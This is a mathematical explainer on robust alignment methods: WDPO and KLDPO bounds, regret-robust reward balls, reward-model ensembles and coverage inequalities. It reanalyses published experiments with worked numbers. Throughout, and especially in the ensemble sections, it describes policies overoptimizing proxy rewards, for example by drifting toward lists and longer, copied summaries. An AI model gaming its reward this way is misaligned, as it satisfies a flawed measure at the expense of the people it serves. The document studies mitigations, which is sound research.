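The choice of d determines which shifts a set covers, so two sets with the same radius can protect against quite different shifts. Consider three sentences: "This drug is safe for children", "This drug is not safe for children" and "Kids can take this medicine". If d counts changed words, the first sentence is close to the second and far from the third. A developer who cares about meaning would want the opposite. Developers usually measure distance between embeddings instead, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text. This tends to bring the third sentence closer to the first, but it may leave the second close as well, because the first two share a topic and nearly all their words. Dong lists among the limitations of robust DPO that the transport cost may not match what people consider similar.

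A preference example also contains two responses and a label, so d has to be defined for changes to each of them. Jian and Yang explicitly set d to half the squared distance between the old and new embeddings when a prompt changes, and to infinity when a response changes. Their set therefore contains new prompts but no new responses. They handle changed labels separately, through the cap on label flips. Xu and colleagues prove their theorem for any distance d, and neither d nor the radius appears in the final bound.

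### From the worst distribution to a gradient penalty

As with KL, the search for the worst distribution reduces to a search over one number. Take any Q within radius ρ of P, a plan that turns P into Q at the least cost, and any number η ≥ 0. The average loss under Q equals the plan's average of ℓ(z′) − η d(z, z′)^p, plus η times its average of d(z, z′)^p. The second average is at most ρ^p. Replacing the first expression by its largest possible value for each z gives

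worst-case loss ≤ ηρ^p + E[ max over z′ of ( ℓ(z′) − η d(z, z′)^p ) ].

Under mild conditions, the best choice of η makes the two sides equal. η sets how heavily movement is penalized. For each training example, the formula maximizes, over all possible examples, the loss minus the penalty for moving there.

No computer can search every possible text for that example. WDPO instead approximates the loss near each training example by a straight line, whose slope is the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. At order 2, the best move is then g / 2η, and minimizing over η gives

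worst-case loss ≈ E[ℓ] + ρ √E[|g|²].

The added term is a gradient penalty. For two comparisons with gradients of length 1 and 3 and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.22, and the worst case moves the comparisons by 0.045 and 0.134, respectively. This penalty emphasizes examples whose loss would change quickly if the text changed a little, whereas KL sets emphasize high-loss examples.

The penalty relies on a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when comparisons move far. Suppose every comparison has a DPO margin of 6, the margin changes linearly with distance, and the radius is just large enough to lower every margin by 1. The ordinary loss and the penalty are both about 0.0025, so the approximate worst case is 0.005. But the same radius also allows one comparison in 144 to move far enough that its margin becomes −6 while the others stay put. That raises the average loss to 0.044,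 about nine times the approximation. The penalty is close to zero when the policy is confident about every label, but the exact worst case still includes comparisons on which the policy is confident and badly wrong.

### Theorem 1, step by step

Xu and colleagues assume a log-linear policy, as they do for KLDPO, with a parameter vector θ of length at most B. The policy gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where ψ(x, y) is a vector of d fixed features with length at most 1. The DPO margin then depends on a comparison only through v, the difference between the feature vectors of its two responses.

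The theorem also needs a regularity assumption that, for every distribution Q in the ambiguity set, the matrix E_Q[vvᵀ] has no eigenvalue below some λ > 0. This means that in every direction of feature space, the squared difference between the two responses must average at least λ. If the responses never differed in some direction, the comparisons would contain no information about θ in that direction.

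The proof has two main steps. Every loss lies between 0 and K = log(1 + e^(4βB)), and the dual formula preserves these limits. The worst-case loss on a sample of n comparisons is therefore within K√(log(2/δ) / 2n) of its value under the true distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ. The regularity assumption then makes the worst-case loss curve upward by at least γλ in every direction, where γ is the same constant as in the KLDPO bound. Parameters far from the optimum must then have a clearly higher loss. Combining the two steps, with θ̂ learned from the sample and θ* optimal for the same robust objective with unlimited data, gives

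‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ √( 8 K² log(2/δ) / (γ² λ² n) ).

### The theorem with numbers in it

Suppose β = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, with 20,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, a typical size for the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. Two feature vectors of length at most 1 have a squared distance of at most 4, which is split across 4,096 directions, so the constant λ is at most 4/4096, or about 0.001. With these values, K is 0.91 and γ is 0.0024.

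With λ at its maximum, the bound on the squared distance is about 15,000. Any two parameter vectors of length at most 1 have a squared distance of at most 4, so the theorem is vacuous. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so reducing it to 4 would take about 280 billion comparisons.

A larger B gives the policy more freedom, and the table shows how it changes the bound. The trivial limit, 4B², also rises.

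| B | Bound with 20,000 comparisons | Trivial limit | Comparisons needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 4 | 280 billion |
| 4 | 50,000 | 64 | 12 billion |
| 10 | 890,000 | 400 | 100 billion |
| 20 | 94 million | 1,600 | 69 trillion |

The bound always gets worse as B grows. Its ratio to the trivial limit improves until B is a little above 4, then worsens as the factor e^(4βB) dominates. Changing β doesn't help, because this ratio depends only on the product βB. With 4,096 features, the theorem needs at least about 12 billion comparisons to be informative, whatever the values of β and B.

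Xu and colleagues also prove a bound for ordinary DPO, so readers can see how much of this comes from robustness. That bound measures distance differently, by how much the margins in the dataset differ between two parameter vectors. With B = 1 and the other values unchanged, it is also vacuous at 20,000 comparisons, but it becomes informative at about 7 million.

Sahu and Wells (2025) argue in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* that the proof of the robust theorem also has a gap. The first step holds for a value of θ chosen before anyone sees the data, but the proof applies it to θ̂, which depends on the data. The same problem affects η. A valid proof has to cover all possible values at once, which makes the bound depend on the number of features. Sahu and Wells add that the original formula looks independent of the number of features only because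 λ hides the dependence.

They repair the argument for their own method, which uses regression to fit reward differences on responses from the current policy. They first get a squared error that shrinks like √(d/n), and then, under further conditions, like d/n. They report that the faster rate carries over to WDPO and KLDPO. But a faster rate doesn't guarantee an informative bound. Their bound for Wasserstein sets omits a constant factor. If that factor is 1, the bound becomes informative at about 6,000 comparisons with ten features, but with 4,096 features it requires at least 800 billion in each round of training.

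### The radius undermines the assumption

Increasing the radius weakens the guarantee even though the radius doesn't appear in the formula, because λ has to hold for every distribution in the set. A larger set contains worse distributions, so λ falls as the radius grows, and beyond some radius no positive λ exists.

For Wasserstein sets, this happens because the responses themselves can change. A large enough set contains a distribution in which the two responses in every comparison are identical. All the feature differences are then zero, so the comparisons give no information about θ.

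A much smaller radius is enough to break the assumption, because the responses only have to coincide in one direction. Suppose d is the ordinary distance between feature vectors, responses can move freely in feature space, and the set uses order 2. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue under the training distribution. Removing the difference in the weakest direction takes a radius of at most √λ₀. With 4,096 features this is at most 0.031, while two responses can be up to 2 apart. At smaller radii, λ is at most (√λ₀ − ρ)². A radius of half √λ₀ therefore cuts λ to at most a quarter of λ₀, and the theorem then requires 16 times as many comparisons.

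KL sets have the same problem for a different reason. Restricting P to an event of probability q gives a distribution whose KL divergence from P is −log q, so a set of radius ρ contains P restricted to any event with probability at least e^(−ρ). Suppose one feature records whether a response is a refusal, and the two responses differ on it in 10% of comparisons. Restricting P to the other 90%, where the feature never differs, gives a distribution at a KL divergence of 0.105. The assumption therefore fails at every radius from 0.105 upward, including 0.14, the smallest radius that covers a group's growth from 5% to 20% of the data.

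If a feature difference follows a bell curve around zero, λ shrinks without reaching zero. At a radius of 0.69, the set includes a distribution made up of only the half of the comparisons with the smallest differences. Their average squared difference is 14% of the original, so the theorem would require about 49 times as many comparisons.

In their discussion of limitations, Xu and colleagues call the assumption moderately restrictive and describe it as a demand on the training data. It also limits the radius, and better data only partly relaxes that limit. Sahu and Wells keep the assumption for the whole set and require it at every training step. Jian and Yang assume less because their version applies only to the prompt changes that maximize the loss and because their cost function rules out copied responses. But their version must still hold at every θ the policy could have, which a developer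 has no practical way to check.

### What the WDPO code optimizes

The theorem is about the exact worst case over a fixed set, but developers use the gradient penalty. Xu and colleagues justify the penalty with a result in which the radius shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so 100 times as much data requires a radius ten times smaller. This suits a set meant to cover sampling error, which also shrinks as data accumulates. But a change in users doesn't get smaller when the developer collects more data from the old users.

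The code also takes the gradient with respect to the output of the model's embedding layer, because it can't differentiate with respect to words. This amounts to moving each token's embedding slightly. The label stays fixed, although the method was developed to handle preference shift, which is a change in the labels. In the theory, d can assign a distance to flipping a label, but the penalty has no corresponding term, so it protects most directly against small changes of wording.

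Xu and colleagues also drop the square root from the penalty and add ρ₀|g|² to each example's loss, because the average under the root is noisy when each processor handles only a few examples. They point out that x is larger than √x when x is above 1, which makes the new penalty an upper bound on the old one. Below 1 the new penalty is smaller, so a gradient of length 0.1 gets a tenth of the intended penalty. That may well happen in their language-model runs, where β = 0.01 multiplies every gradient.

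The squared penalty corresponds to fixing the dual multiplier at η = 1/(4ρ₀). The effective radius is therefore 2ρ₀ times the root-mean-square gradient, rather than ρ₀ itself, and it shrinks during training if the gradients do, much as KLDPO's radius shrinks at a fixed temperature. Jian and Yang likewise fix the multiplier, and they also limit how far each prompt may move, which excludes distributions where a few prompts move a long way.

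Real policies aren't log-linear either. Xu and colleagues say that their analysis extends to smooth neural networks, but the proof uses the margin's linearity in θ. With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex, and the curvature step needs a new argument.

Even if θ̂ were close to θ*, θ* might not be good for users. If the set is large enough to flip half the labels on every comparison, any policy has an average loss of at least log 2 on each comparison, whatever its margin. The reference policy achieves exactly log 2 on all of them, so it is optimal. The theorem would still be true, but training would converge to a policy that has learned nothing from the comparisons.

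### Experiments under shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues also make a practical case for both robust methods that doesn't depend on the theorem. They argue that ordinary DPO is sensitive to changes in preferences, and that the robust methods fit easily into existing training code and did better in three sets of experiments.

In the emotion experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue short texts. A second copy of GPT-2, which had been trained to recognize emotions and did so with 84% accuracy, supplied the rewards. The training labels came from a mixture of 90% fear and 10% anger. They then scored the policies on mixtures with more anger. DPO did best near the training mixture but dropped sharply as anger increased. WDPO and KLDPO stayed nearly level and beat DPO under the shift.

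A policy that stays closer to the reference policy would also be less sensitive to the mixture. All the runs used β = 0.1, so the experiment can't separate robustness from milder training. Running ordinary DPO with several larger values of β would help settle this.

The next experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on labels from equal mixtures of two qualities, using three pairs, and evaluated it on five scores. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores for every pair. One pair was correctness and helpfulness, which were also two of the five scores, so the robust methods beat DPO even on the qualities used for training. Robustness to shift would not be expected to help there, so some of the gain probably comes from better training in general.

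In the third experiment, the policy generated ten responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores formed a training pair. The table gives the scores after training, in percent, on six public tests: instruction following (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), multistep reasoning about stories (MUSR) and general knowledge (MMLU). Where there were several settings, it shows the one with the highest IFEval score.

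| Model size and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, DPO | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1 billion, WDPO | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 1 billion, KLDPO | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 billion, WDPO | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| 3 billion, KLDPO | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 8 billion, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
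| 8 billion, KLDPO | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

WDPO's clearest gains are in instruction following. The six tests contain 39 subtasks. On the smallest model, WDPO beat DPO on 21, tied on 3 and lost on 15. Xu and colleagues report no error bars. They didn't train the 8-billion-parameter model with WDPO because they lacked the computing power for the second gradient computation that the penalty needs at every step.

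Most of KLDPO's drop on MUSR with the largest model comes from two of the test's three subtasks. Accuracy fell from 40% to 26% on tracking where objects are, and from 35% to 28% on assigning people to teams.

The 8-billion-parameter model's DPO score of 3% in mathematics is suspicious, since the 1-billion-parameter model scored 8% with the same method. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO for one epoch, also on responses scored by ArmoRM, and it scored 75% on IFEval and 20% in mathematics, close to KLDPO's scores. The two groups' data and test settings may differ, but most likely two epochs of DPO damaged the model in Xu and colleagues' setup and KLDPO avoided most of the damage. That is useful, but it isn't robustness to a shift in preferences. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Jian and Yang's DPO matched KLDPO in mathematics but scored only 62% on IFEval,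 so KLDPO's lead in instruction following may be real there.

### An outside test of WDPO

Jian and Yang also compared WDPO with TPO in their emotion benchmark. The table shows the worst-served group's accuracy, in percent, on their two models.

| What changed after training | 0.5 billion, DPO | 0.5 billion, WDPO | 1 billion, DPO | 1 billion, WDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
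| Group proportions | 76.2 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 80.9 |
| Prompts, with synonyms swapped in | 77.0 | 82.2 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Preferences | 78.2 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| All three | 76.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 81.2 |

WDPO beats DPO in every row on the smaller model and loses in every row but one on the larger model. The exception is the synonym test, which also has the largest gain under shift on the smaller model. This fits what the code does, since swapping in a synonym is close to a small move in embedding space. Under changed preferences, the shift WDPO was designed for, it gained 3.3 points over DPO on the smaller model and lost 1.7 on the larger one.

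Neither group measured whether its test shifts lay inside the ambiguity set, so even the good results don't test the guarantee. This would be easy to check for KL sets in the emotion experiments, because the researchers wrote the reward functions for both training and testing and could calculate how likely each response was to win before and after the shift. A comparison whose first response wins 80% of the time in training and 30% in testing contributes a KL divergence of 0.58. The average over all comparisons is the smallest radius that covers the shift, and the researchers could compare it with the radius that KLDPO's temperature implied during training. For WDPO, they would first have to choose a distance between a comparison and the same comparison with its label flipped.

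## Ambiguity sets around the reward model

A developer can also treat the reward, rather than the data, as uncertain. The ambiguity set then contains every reward function close enough to the proxy, and training optimizes the policy for the worst case among them. This handles policy shift better than a set built around comparisons, because it can lower the score of a response that nobody has compared. It doesn't protect against new prompts, because training still averages over the same prompt distribution.

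### From a distribution of rewards to a ball

Wang and colleagues build such a set with the Wasserstein distance. Fix a prompt and number its possible responses from 1 to n, so that a reward function becomes a list of n scores. Different users have different lists, which makes the true reward a distribution over lists. The set contains every distribution within a distance δ of the proxy's list r̂, where the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. (Here δ is a radius, not a failure probability.)

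This set is simpler than it looks. A policy's value is an average of rewards, so it depends only on the average list, s. All the probability starts at r̂, and turning it into a distribution with average s costs at least Σ|sᵢ − r̂ᵢ|. Moving all of it to s costs exactly that much. The average lists in the set are therefore those with

Σ |sᵢ − r̂ᵢ| ≤ δ,

which mathematicians call an ℓ1 ball. The differences between users have dropped out, so the method treats a response that half the users love and half hate like one that everybody finds mediocre.

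### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Let πᵢ be the probability that the policy gives response i. Lowering that response's score by one point lowers the policy's average by πᵢ, so the most harmful use of the radius is to spend all of it on the most probable response:

worst-case value = Σ πᵢ r̂ᵢ − δ · max πᵢ.

Ordinary DRO maximizes this number. Wang and colleagues argue that it makes a policy too cautious, and they minimize worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same reward. Suppose the best policy always gives response i. Raising that response's score by δ adds δ to the rival's average but only δπᵢ to the policy's own, so the gap widens by δ(1 − πᵢ). No other use of the radius widens it more, which gives

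worst-case regret = max over i of [ r̂ᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ) ] − Σ πⱼ r̂ⱼ.

The table works this out for three responses with proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and δ = 1.

| Probabilities | Average proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.07 |

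The value-robust policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Value robustness always spreads probability evenly over some number of top-scoring responses, however the proxy ranks them against each other. The regret-robust policy's probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Wang and colleagues call this solution water-filling. Each response below the top gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if its score r̂ᵢ exceeds a threshold t (0.4 here), and the top response gets the rest.

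If the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the proxy, the regret-robust policy is provably at least as good as the value-robust one. But in that case a developer doesn't need robustness. If the true rewards equal the proxy's, the regret-robust policy earns 0.92 and the value-robust one 0.90, while the greedy policy, which always gives the proxy's top response, earns 1.00. If the proxy swaps the first two responses, an error well inside the ball, the value-robust policy earns 0.90, the regret-robust one 0.88 and the greedy one 0.80.

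The regret-robust policy doesn't always have the better bound either when the set weights each error by how often the response occurs in the data. Suppose one response makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%, and the common one is truly better. If no reward in the set makes the rare response best, the bound on the regret-robust policy's shortfall is zero. If some reward does, the bound is proportional to 1/0.1, or 10, while the value-robust bound is proportional to 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

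### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small chat model, without a KL penalty. They first fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, after which the two agreed on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The main baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which here samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group.

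The regret-robust method keeps GRPO and adds a bonus for responses that have a high proxy reward but that the policy rarely gives. One version gives the whole bonus to a single response in the group. Another spreads it over the group and enlarges the radius as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The comparison also includes two ways of combining five reward models, as well as BSPO and InfoRM. BSPO penalizes tokens outside the range of the training data. InfoRM subtracts a penalty computed by a second model that compresses each response.

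The table gives each method's highest gold reward during training and the proxy reward at the same point, both measured as gains over the initial policy and averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, spread bonus | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret-robust, single bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
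| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 |
| Value-robust DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The spread version beats GRPO by 0.16, and value-robust DRO does worst. The single-bonus version, which follows the theory more directly, does slightly worse than ordinary training. At the default radius of 40, its bonus is probably far larger than the differences in proxy reward. After GRPO's normalization, the response that receives the bonus would get an advantage of about 3.9 and the other fifteen about −0.26, almost regardless of their proxy rewards.

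Wang and colleagues also emphasize that the spread version has the smallest gap between gold and proxy reward among the strong methods (1.10, compared with 1.15 for PPO). This gap means little, because the two rewards come from different models with different scales.

Two further tests changed the proxy. The first used the same proxy without fine-tuning, which agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs. The methods' gold rewards differed more, and there was more overoptimization. The second used a larger proxy, which agreed on 95.2% of pairs, and most of the methods ended with similar gold rewards. Wang and colleagues conclude that regret robustness helps most when the proxy is informative but imperfect. They show these results only as curves, without a table of peak rewards.

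The gold model contributed heavily to the winning result, although it never supplied a training reward for the policy. It labeled the proxy's training data, and Wang and colleagues used it to make a first estimate of the radius, tune the remaining settings and find each method's peak. They searched roughly 40 combinations of settings for the regret-robust method but describe no such search for the baselines. A developer with only human comparisons can't estimate the radius this way, because the estimate requires the numerical difference between proxy and true scores. Human comparisons could still guide the tuning, but this would require many more labels.

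### What radius the theory needs

The guarantee holds if the true reward is in the ball, so δ must be at least the sum of the proxy's errors over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the benchmark's 128-token limit, there are about 10⁶⁴⁰ responses. If the proxy is off by 0.1 on average, δ must be at least about 10⁶³⁹.

At that radius the guarantees are vacuous. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case value is above zero only if no response has a probability above 10⁻⁶³⁹, ten times its probability in uniformly random text. A policy that reliably answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France fails this condition. The regret guarantee becomes vacuous at a much smaller radius. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least δ(1 − 1/n) − 1, so once δ is a little above 2, it exceeds 1, the maximum possible regret on this scale.

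A very large radius also changes which policy is optimal. In the three-response example, raising δ to 10 gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.27 under regret robustness and exactly a third each under value robustness. Both approach the uniform policy as δ grows, because the ball does not distinguish fluent answers from gibberish.

Wang and colleagues understate how large δ must be before every response gets some probability. They say δ must exceed the sum of all the responses' leads over the worst one. Suppose one response scores 1, nine score 0, and δ = 2. Their formula gives the top response 55% and the others 5% each, for a worst-case regret of 1.35, but always giving the top response has a worst-case regret of only 1. Their theorem implies that δ must also reach the sum of the responses' shortfalls from the best one, which is 9 here.

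To avoid these enormous numbers in the experiments, Wang and colleagues multiply δ by 16/n, the ratio of the group's size to the number of possible responses, and set the result to 40. The original radius is therefore 2.5n, or an average error of 2.5 points per response. If all proxy scores lie within 2.5 points of their average, the exact regret-robust policy at that radius gives no response more than twice its probability in random text. The growing radius was even larger, probably around 300 when the gold reward peaked. The policy that scored 1.43 is therefore almost certainly not the one the theorem describes.

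The bonus itself departs from the theory too. Let pₖ be response k's share of the group's total probability, let aₖ = exp((r̂ₖ − δ′pₖ)/τ), where δ′ is the rescaled radius and τ is a temperature of 2, and let G be the group size. The published formula is

bonus for response k = δ′ · G · aₖ / Σ (aⱼ / pⱼ).

If all the responses are equally probable, the bonus rises with the proxy reward, so it favors the responses that GRPO already favors. When the probabilities are uneven, the least probable response makes the denominator very large. If its share is one in a million and the proxy rewards are equal, no response gets a bonus above 0.0006 at a radius of 40. Shares can easily be that uneven, since two 100-token responses whose tokens differ in probability by 10% on average already differ by a factor of about 14,000 overall. The correction may have been close to zero in many groups, which Wang and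 colleagues could check by recording its size during training.

Other sets tie the permitted errors to the reference policy instead of treating all responses alike. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy to do well under the worst reward that is still correlated with the proxy. This correlation is measured only on actions the reference policy takes, so the reward for actions it never takes could be arbitrarily low. Without further limits on the reward, such as requiring it to be linear in known features, all policies that ever take one of these unseen actions are equally bad in the worst case. The paper's default measure of worst-case performance therefore leaves out unseen actions, even though a proxy is least reliable on them.

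### Ensembles as ambiguity sets

Reward-model ensembles are an older and more common way to allow for errors in the reward. The developer trains several reward models and combines their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining them: the mean score, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

The minimum of the ensemble's scores is a worst case over an implicit ambiguity set. This set is larger than the ensemble, because the minimum can come from a different member for each response. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 0.5 according to either member, but its average minimum score is 0. The average minimum score is a valid lower bound on the policy's true reward if, for each response the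 policy gives, at least one member doesn't overrate it.

The minimum is also meaningless unless the members' scores share a common level, which comparisons don't determine. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) sets that level by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the three rules are related. For each response, they let the worst case reweight the members' scores, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The KL dual, with its signs reversed, gives the combined reward

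−τ log( average of exp(−r/τ) over the members ).

This approaches the mean as τ grows and the minimum as τ shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). The table compares the two formulas for ten members, eight of which score a response 1 and two of which score it 0.

| τ | Exact worst case | Mean minus variance / 2τ |
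|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At τ = 0.05, the variance penalty puts the reward well below every member's score, which no reweighting of the members can do.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. Coste and colleagues found a β of 0.01 useful, which would make λ 50, but they used a λ of 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.1 in a PPO run. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned λ may compensate for scores whose spread doesn't match their real uncertainty. With five ensemble members, the variance estimate alone has a relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues also use a Bayesian argument to derive a formula with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty raises the reward. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify caution, so being cautious is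 the developer's choice.

### The original experiments and the reply

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five smaller proxies. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree. The proxies in each ensemble had the same pretrained model and training data, and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

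With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither the ensemble minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. Four ensemble members gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little.

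The benchmark of Wang and colleagues is weak evidence against ensembles, although both ensembles there did worse than GRPO with one proxy. The ensembles consisted of five small language models of different kinds, while GRPO used a fine-tuned 184-million-parameter proxy. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of combining models with the effect of using different models.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models for each of three tasks. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed about responses from policies trained against one of them. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run, so the ensembles of Coste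 and colleagues probably understated the uncertainty.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n summarization with the largest proxy reward models, the chosen summaries beat the initial policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and taking the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. In reinforcement learning, ensembles from different pretraining runs had the least overoptimization, but they did not eliminate it.

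### When every member makes the same mistake

If all the members give a bad response 2 points, then the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all give it 2 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. The individual reward models encouraged the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but that far from the training data all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

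Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) considers reward models drawn independently from one training process. As the number of models n grows, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model, and the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. If that average equals the true reward, the errors cancel. Otherwise, the policy converges to one that exploits the shared error.

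The rate also has a very large constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, it can reach e^(2/β)/β, which is about 5 billion at β = 0.1. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 over the reference policy's responses and the members' scores typically differ from their average by 0.1. With the constant at its maximum, it takes about 10¹⁶ reward models to bring the bound on the remaining gap below 1.

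A variance penalty can even make a shared error worse. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. They propose weighting the KL constraint by the variance σ² of each response's score. The resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to

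π₀(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y)) ).

They prove that a closely related policy, which constrains squared changes in probability instead of the KL divergence, is no more likely to fall below the reference policy than one that ignores the variance. In a simulation with 1,000 responses and widely differing variances, their method cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering its mean. When the variances were similar, the method made little difference.

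The theorem assumes that each score is the true reward plus independent noise with an average of zero, which rules out shared errors. In the formula, halving the variance has the same effect on a response's probability as doubling its score. If all ten reward models overrate lists by the same amount, the variance for lists is low, and the policy shifts toward them faster than it would with an ordinary KL penalty.

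## Coverage: how reward error grows as the policy moves away from its data

The schematic theorem allows for the reward model's mistakes by subtracting C·e from a policy's measured proxy reward. Here C is the coverage constant and e is the reward model's error on its training data. A short inequality shows where C·e comes from and how quickly it grows as the policy moves away from that data.

### The change-of-measure inequality

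Let P₀ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the reward model's training data, and let P_π be the distribution when the tuned policy answers users. For each response, let u be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and let w be the density ratio P_π / P₀. The gap between the policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is the average of u under P_π, and

E_π[u] = E₀[w · u] ≤ √E₀[w²] · √E₀[u²] = C · e.

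The first equality holds because weighting each training response by w turns an average over the data into an average over the policy's responses, provided that C is finite. The next step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. One of these is the reward model's root-mean-square error, e, and the other is the coverage coefficient C. Since w averages 1 over the data, the average of w² is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so

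C = √(1 + χ²(P_π ‖ P₀)).

Suppose 90% of the training responses are paragraphs and 10% are lists, while the tuned policy writes each half the time. The density ratios are 0.56 and 5, and C is 1.67. If the reward model overrates every list by 0.3 and scores paragraphs correctly, e is 0.095. The inequality then limits the gap to 0.158, and the actual gap is 0.15. If the model instead overrates every paragraph by 0.1 and scores lists correctly, e and the limit stay the same, but the gap is only 0.05. The inequality is close to exact when the errors fall on responses the policy has come to favor, and optimizing a proxy tends to produce this situation.

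### The other terms in the bound

Tang and colleagues bound the KL-penalized objective, which is the average reward minus β times the average of ℓ, the log of a response's density ratio between the tuned and reference policies. A few extreme values of ℓ can make this average unstable, so developers often clip it to the range from −τ to τ. With n prompts and K responses to each, the bound is the sum of three errors:

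- sampling: (1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK))
- reward shift: C · e
- KL clipping: β times the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ

With β = 0.1, δ = 0.05, 10,000 prompts and four responses to each, setting τ = 10 keeps the sampling error to at most 0.07. But a policy 27 nats from the reference has an average ℓ of 27, so clipping at 10 removes at least 17 on average, and the clipping term is at least 1.7. Raising τ to 50 could nearly eliminate the clipping term but would increase the sampling term to 0.24. Tang and colleagues show that the best τ clips a specific fraction of responses, which is 4.4% in this example.

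The best way to divide an evaluation budget depends on how much of it each prompt and response uses. If every response uses the same amount, one response per prompt is best. If reading a prompt uses eight times as much as writing a response, four responses per prompt is best. These choices affect only the sampling term, and adding evaluation prompts does not reduce C·e.

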